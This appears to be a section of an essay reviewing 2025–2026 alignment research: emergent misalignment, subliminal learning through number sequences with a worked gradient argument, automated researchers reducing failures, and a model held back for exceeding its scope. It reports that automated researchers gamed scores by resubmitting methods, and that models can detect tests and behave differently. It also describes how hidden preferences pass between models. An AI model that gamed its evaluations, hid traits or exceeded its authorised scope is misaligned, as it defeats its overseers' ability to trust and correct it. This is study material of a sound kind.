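In 2025, Betley and co-authors fine-tuned safety-trained language models on data containing code with security holes. The resulting models sometimes gave harmful replies to unrelated messages such as "I am bored". Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports it in several model families and sizes, even when fine-tuning changes the weights only through a very small add-on.

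Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, studied how this broader change relates to the training loss. They fine-tuned models, mostly with 32 billion parameters, on narrow collections of bad material such as risky financial advice. They then asked the models up to 1,414 ordinary questions unrelated to the training data and had other models judge the answers. In most cases, the lower the training loss, the more harmful the answers became, so reducing the loss as intended also increased the unwanted behaviour.

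Zhang and colleagues also tried to train the model on the financial advice without making it behave worse elsewhere. They tried five different schedules for the step size, and no run fitted the advice equally well while behaving clearly better elsewhere. They varied only the schedule, so weights that do both may still exist. They cite earlier work by Soligo and co-authors, which found that training reaches a generally misaligned solution more easily than one misaligned only on the narrow task. If so, emergent misalignment is an example of implicit bias.

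There are several other explanations. One is that the model has learned from human writing how malicious characters behave, and that training on bad code or advice makes it behave more like one. Another is that fine-tuning releases harmful abilities that safety training had suppressed. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) criticises accounts that depend on changing a model's internal activity in subjectively defined ways. It considers whether the effect is surprising at all given the original model, and examines how similar that model's representations of the relevant data already are.

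Some of the broad misalignment may come from fine-tuning in general rather than from bad examples. Zhang and colleagues made two training sets from the same chemistry questions on a public website, one with the most upvoted answers and one with the most downvoted. Both caused broad misalignment, although the downvoted answers caused more. For this reason, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* compares each harmful training set with a matched harmless one, and measures eight kinds of bad behaviour separately from any loss of ability. It still describes the cause of the broad misalignment as contested.

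People can make useful predictions without a complete explanation. Before the narrow fine-tuning, Zhang and colleagues recorded a model's internal activity as it read each question, and they used this to predict how harmful its answers would be afterwards. The predictions explained 20% to 50% of the variation between questions, so their typical error was about 11% to 29% smaller than if the researchers had guessed the average for every question. They had to fit their predictor to scores from models that had already been through the fine-tuning, so they did not make the predictions before training.

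### A preference passed on through numbers

Cloud and co-authors reported an even stranger effect in 2025, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual experiment:

1. Tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, and ask it to continue sequences of random numbers.
2. Discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
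3. Fine-tune a "student" model on about 10,000 of the remaining answers.
4. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

In some cases, the student names cats far more often than before, although no animal appears in its training data. Someone who read every example would find nothing wrong with the data.

Cloud and co-authors proved a theorem that explains how this can happen when the teacher and student start from the same weights. The argument is short if each model takes one small step:

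1. Learning the preference changes the teacher's weights by a list of small amounts d.
2. For some unrelated input, let g be the list of slopes, that is, how fast the output changes with each weight. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about g·d, the sum of each slope times the matching change.
3. The student takes a gradient step to reduce the squared difference between the outputs. Its weights change by a positive number times (g·d) × g.
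4. To see how far this change points in the teacher's direction, multiply it by d in the same way. The result is a positive number times (g·d)², which can't be negative.

Suppose a student starts with the same weights as its teacher, and two of the teacher's weights then change by 0.2 and 0.1. On an unrelated input, the output's slopes with respect to these weights are 1 and −1, so the teacher's and student's outputs differ by 0.1. With a step size of 0.25, training changes the student's weights by 0.05 and −0.05, which makes its output match the teacher's. The second weight moves away from the teacher's, but the distance between the two sets of weights falls from about 0.224 to 0.212. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the general condition that a small enough update brings the student closer to the teacher whenever the dot product of the update and the difference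 in weights (teacher minus student) is positive.

If the teacher was changed by one gradient step on some task, the student's step also lowers the loss on that task or leaves it unchanged, to a first approximation. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) shows this for networks with two separate groups of outputs. The teacher learns to recognise handwritten digits with one group. The student copies only the other group, on inputs of random noise, and still becomes better than chance at recognising digits because both groups depend on the same earlier layers.

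The theorem allows the product g·d to be zero, in which case nothing transfers. Over many steps, the slopes change and the other training examples also affect the weights, so the exact square in step 4 disappears, though Li and colleagues argue that part of it persists. If the teacher and student start from different weights, their slopes differ too, and the argument no longer works.

The effect can still occur in that case. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used small models whose pre-training history they knew and trained many students on number sequences. For each condition, the table gives the share of students that favoured the target animal more than every comparison student did. The last column gives the typical rise in the animal's probability among those students.

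| Teacher and student | Students above every comparison | Median rise, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

A shared start is therefore sufficient under the theorem's assumptions but not necessary, though it greatly affects the size of the effect. Part of the transfer can also be explained by how often the teacher used each number. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with independent random ones that matched only those frequencies, and in one family of models this kept 40% to 92% of the transfer.

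Nief and colleagues think subliminal learning is fragile. They used LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on for each layer. With the model's usual system prompt, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% in their best setting for wolves. When they removed that prompt for the final questions, the share was only 12.9%. The effect also disappeared when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues found transfer when training all the weights, but in a much smaller model, so neither result settles what happens in the largest models.

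Some interventions prevent or reduce the transfer. Nief and colleagues cite work by Schrodi and co-authors in which ignoring the tokens where the teacher's and student's predictions differ eliminated the transfer. Tang and colleagues instead trained the student on the teacher's probabilities. In their experiments, leaving animal names out of the loss sharply reduced the transfer but did not eliminate it.

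Predicting how much of a teacher's preference will transfer to a student is less reliable. When students learn from numbers, the strength of the teacher's own preference predicts the transfer well. But in the experiments with probabilities, the teacher had learned its preference from documents, and moving the relevant statements from the end of each document to the start greatly reduced the transfer. The teacher was about as biased as before, so a developer who measured only that bias would have predicted the transfer poorly.

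### Ten failures that training reduced

The best recent evidence for control comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). Chen, Wen and Kirchner used Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic language model, as an automated researcher to devise training methods for correcting ten failures in other models, including deception, invented claims, flattery and obeying instructions hidden in data.

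For each failure, five automated researchers worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each read earlier results, proposed a method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes and received a score on three to five safety tests. The score on each test was the share of the gap to perfect performance that the method closed, so raising a result from 60% to 80% scored one half. The overall score was the geometric mean of these scores, so a method got zero if even one test result did not improve. The rules forbade copying behaviour from a stronger model and excluded methods that significantly reduced ability in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

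The highest-scoring method for each of the ten failures also improved on the original model in a test the automated researchers had never seen. Methods chosen with the help of that test kept their gains on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger and did better in nearly all of a separate set of simulated conversations designed to provoke the failure. Optimising for a single test did not produce improvements that carried over, as one would expect if many different solutions fit a narrow measure.

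Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours for each idea. The ideas covered seven of the failures, and the best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favours the automated methods, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the automated score was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

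Mitigation was only partial in two runs on flattery with the complete setup, where the best methods closed 23% and 29% of the gap. Correcting one failure can also make another worse, so in a later experiment the automated researcher had to improve all ten together. This time the researcher was a different model, Claude Sonnet 5, working on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the best version scored 65%, compared with 72% for the released model, and its extra training used only about 2,400 examples. Those examples don't account for the whole score, because the early version had already received some training on good behaviour. Several members of the team work at or with Anthropic, which makes both models, so an independent replication would be valuable.

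The study is good evidence that developers can reduce a failure once they can measure it. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvements survive a long period of further reinforcement learning. They also caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly repeated submissions of the same method to get a luckier score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a worse possibility, in which automated research produces a convincing case that a model is safe, but the case contains an error that neither people nor other AI systems notice. Public tests with known answers reduce this risk, but many important questions about a model lack such tests.

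### A model that OpenAI held back

Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Reliably staying within scope is the property in claim C, and one of the world's best-funded developers had not achieved it in a model it intended to sell.

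The decision shows that control of the training procedure was not enough to produce the required behaviour on schedule, but not that further training couldn't fix the problem. OpenAI still controlled the release and used test results to decide on it. Someone who thinks that control is partial and experimental would expect cases like this. Yudkowsky and Soares would worry more about a later model whose failures don't show up in the tests.

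### Two inferences that fail

A mathematical training procedure doesn't by itself give people control over what a model learns. The 50 image classifiers were all trained with the same equations, but they behaved differently on altered photographs. Mathematics gives control over a property when a proof connects the procedure to that property. There is such a proof that the bank's credit score never falls as income rises, because the model's architecture rules out negative weights. There is no such proof that an assistant is honest with strangers, however precisely training minimises the loss.

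A better version of the argument is that gradients let developers correct any behaviour they can score. The mitigation study supports this to a limited degree for ten behaviours. It gives little evidence about how a model behaves in situations that nobody has scored, and the experiments on insecure code show that correcting one behaviour can damage others.

People can sometimes control a system they don't understand, so the second inference, that nobody can control a trained model because nobody understands it, doesn't follow. Doctors used general anaesthetics successfully for more than a century without knowing how they work, by measuring a dose, watching its effect and adjusting the next one. The automated researchers did something similar when they chose training methods by their results. A guarantee can also come from outside the model, as when a shield brakes a car whose controller nobody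 understands.

Understanding a model isn't enough to control it either. A developer might discover exactly why a model lies and still be unable to stop the lying without making the model less useful. *If Anyone Builds It* makes this point about interpretability research, even though it strongly supports that research.

Lack of understanding does limit the kind of control people can have. Doctors learned about anaesthetics from patients who resembled their next patients and whose reactions didn't depend on knowing they were in a trial. A language model may meet situations unlike any in its tests, and it may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Without knowledge of the mechanism, the evidence extends only to situations similar to those already tested. This is a serious problem for claim C, which includes the word "never", and for harms so large that even one would be unacceptable.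 It is a smaller problem for claim B, where a developer can count errors and correct them.

Proofs based on an understanding of how a model works would extend further, but so far researchers have produced them only for tiny models, such as those that pick the largest of four numbers.

### Forecasts registered before training

The three views make different predictions about how well people can foresee the effects of training. A direct test would ask them to write down their forecasts before the training takes place:

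1. An independent team prepares, say, 40 sets of fine-tuning data. Some contain narrow bad behaviour, some contain matched good behaviour, and some contain data from another model with a hidden preference.
2. Forecasters may inspect the data, the starting weights and the results of earlier experiments. For each set, they state how much every behaviour on a list will change.
3. They submit the forecasts to someone who keeps them sealed. Only then does the team train the models.
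4. The team measures the listed behaviours, along with others that it kept secret from the forecasters. For the secret ones, forecasters submit a general rule beforehand, such as a program that predicts the change in the answer to any question.
5. It compares the errors with those of two simple forecasts, one that predicts no change and one that predicts the average change from earlier experiments.

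If Belrose and Pope are right about how directly training shapes a model, good forecasters should beat the simple forecasts by a wide margin on both the listed and the secret behaviours. Yudkowsky and Soares's view suggests that forecasts will be poor for the secret behaviours and get worse as models become more capable. On the third view, forecasts should be accurate for behaviours similar to those in earlier experiments and unreliable elsewhere. None of these authors has proposed this test or agreed to be judged by it, so they would first have to agree that these predictions represent their positions fairly.

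Good forecasts would show that behaviour is predictable, but not that people can control it. A second part of the test could ask another team to change one behaviour by a stated amount while keeping all the others within a stated range. The team would check its work using only the listed behaviours, and the organisers would measure the secret ones afterwards. A team that succeeded repeatedly would have shown that it could both make an intended change and limit side effects, at least for those models and behaviours.

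Chen and colleagues suggest a related project. They would train a forecaster on past generations of models to predict new or rare failures in the next generation from information available beforehand. Researchers already know how past generations failed, so they could check the forecaster's accuracy before relying on it. But developers change their methods between generations, as they did when they introduced reasoning models, and a forecaster trained on the old methods may miss failures that come from the new ones.
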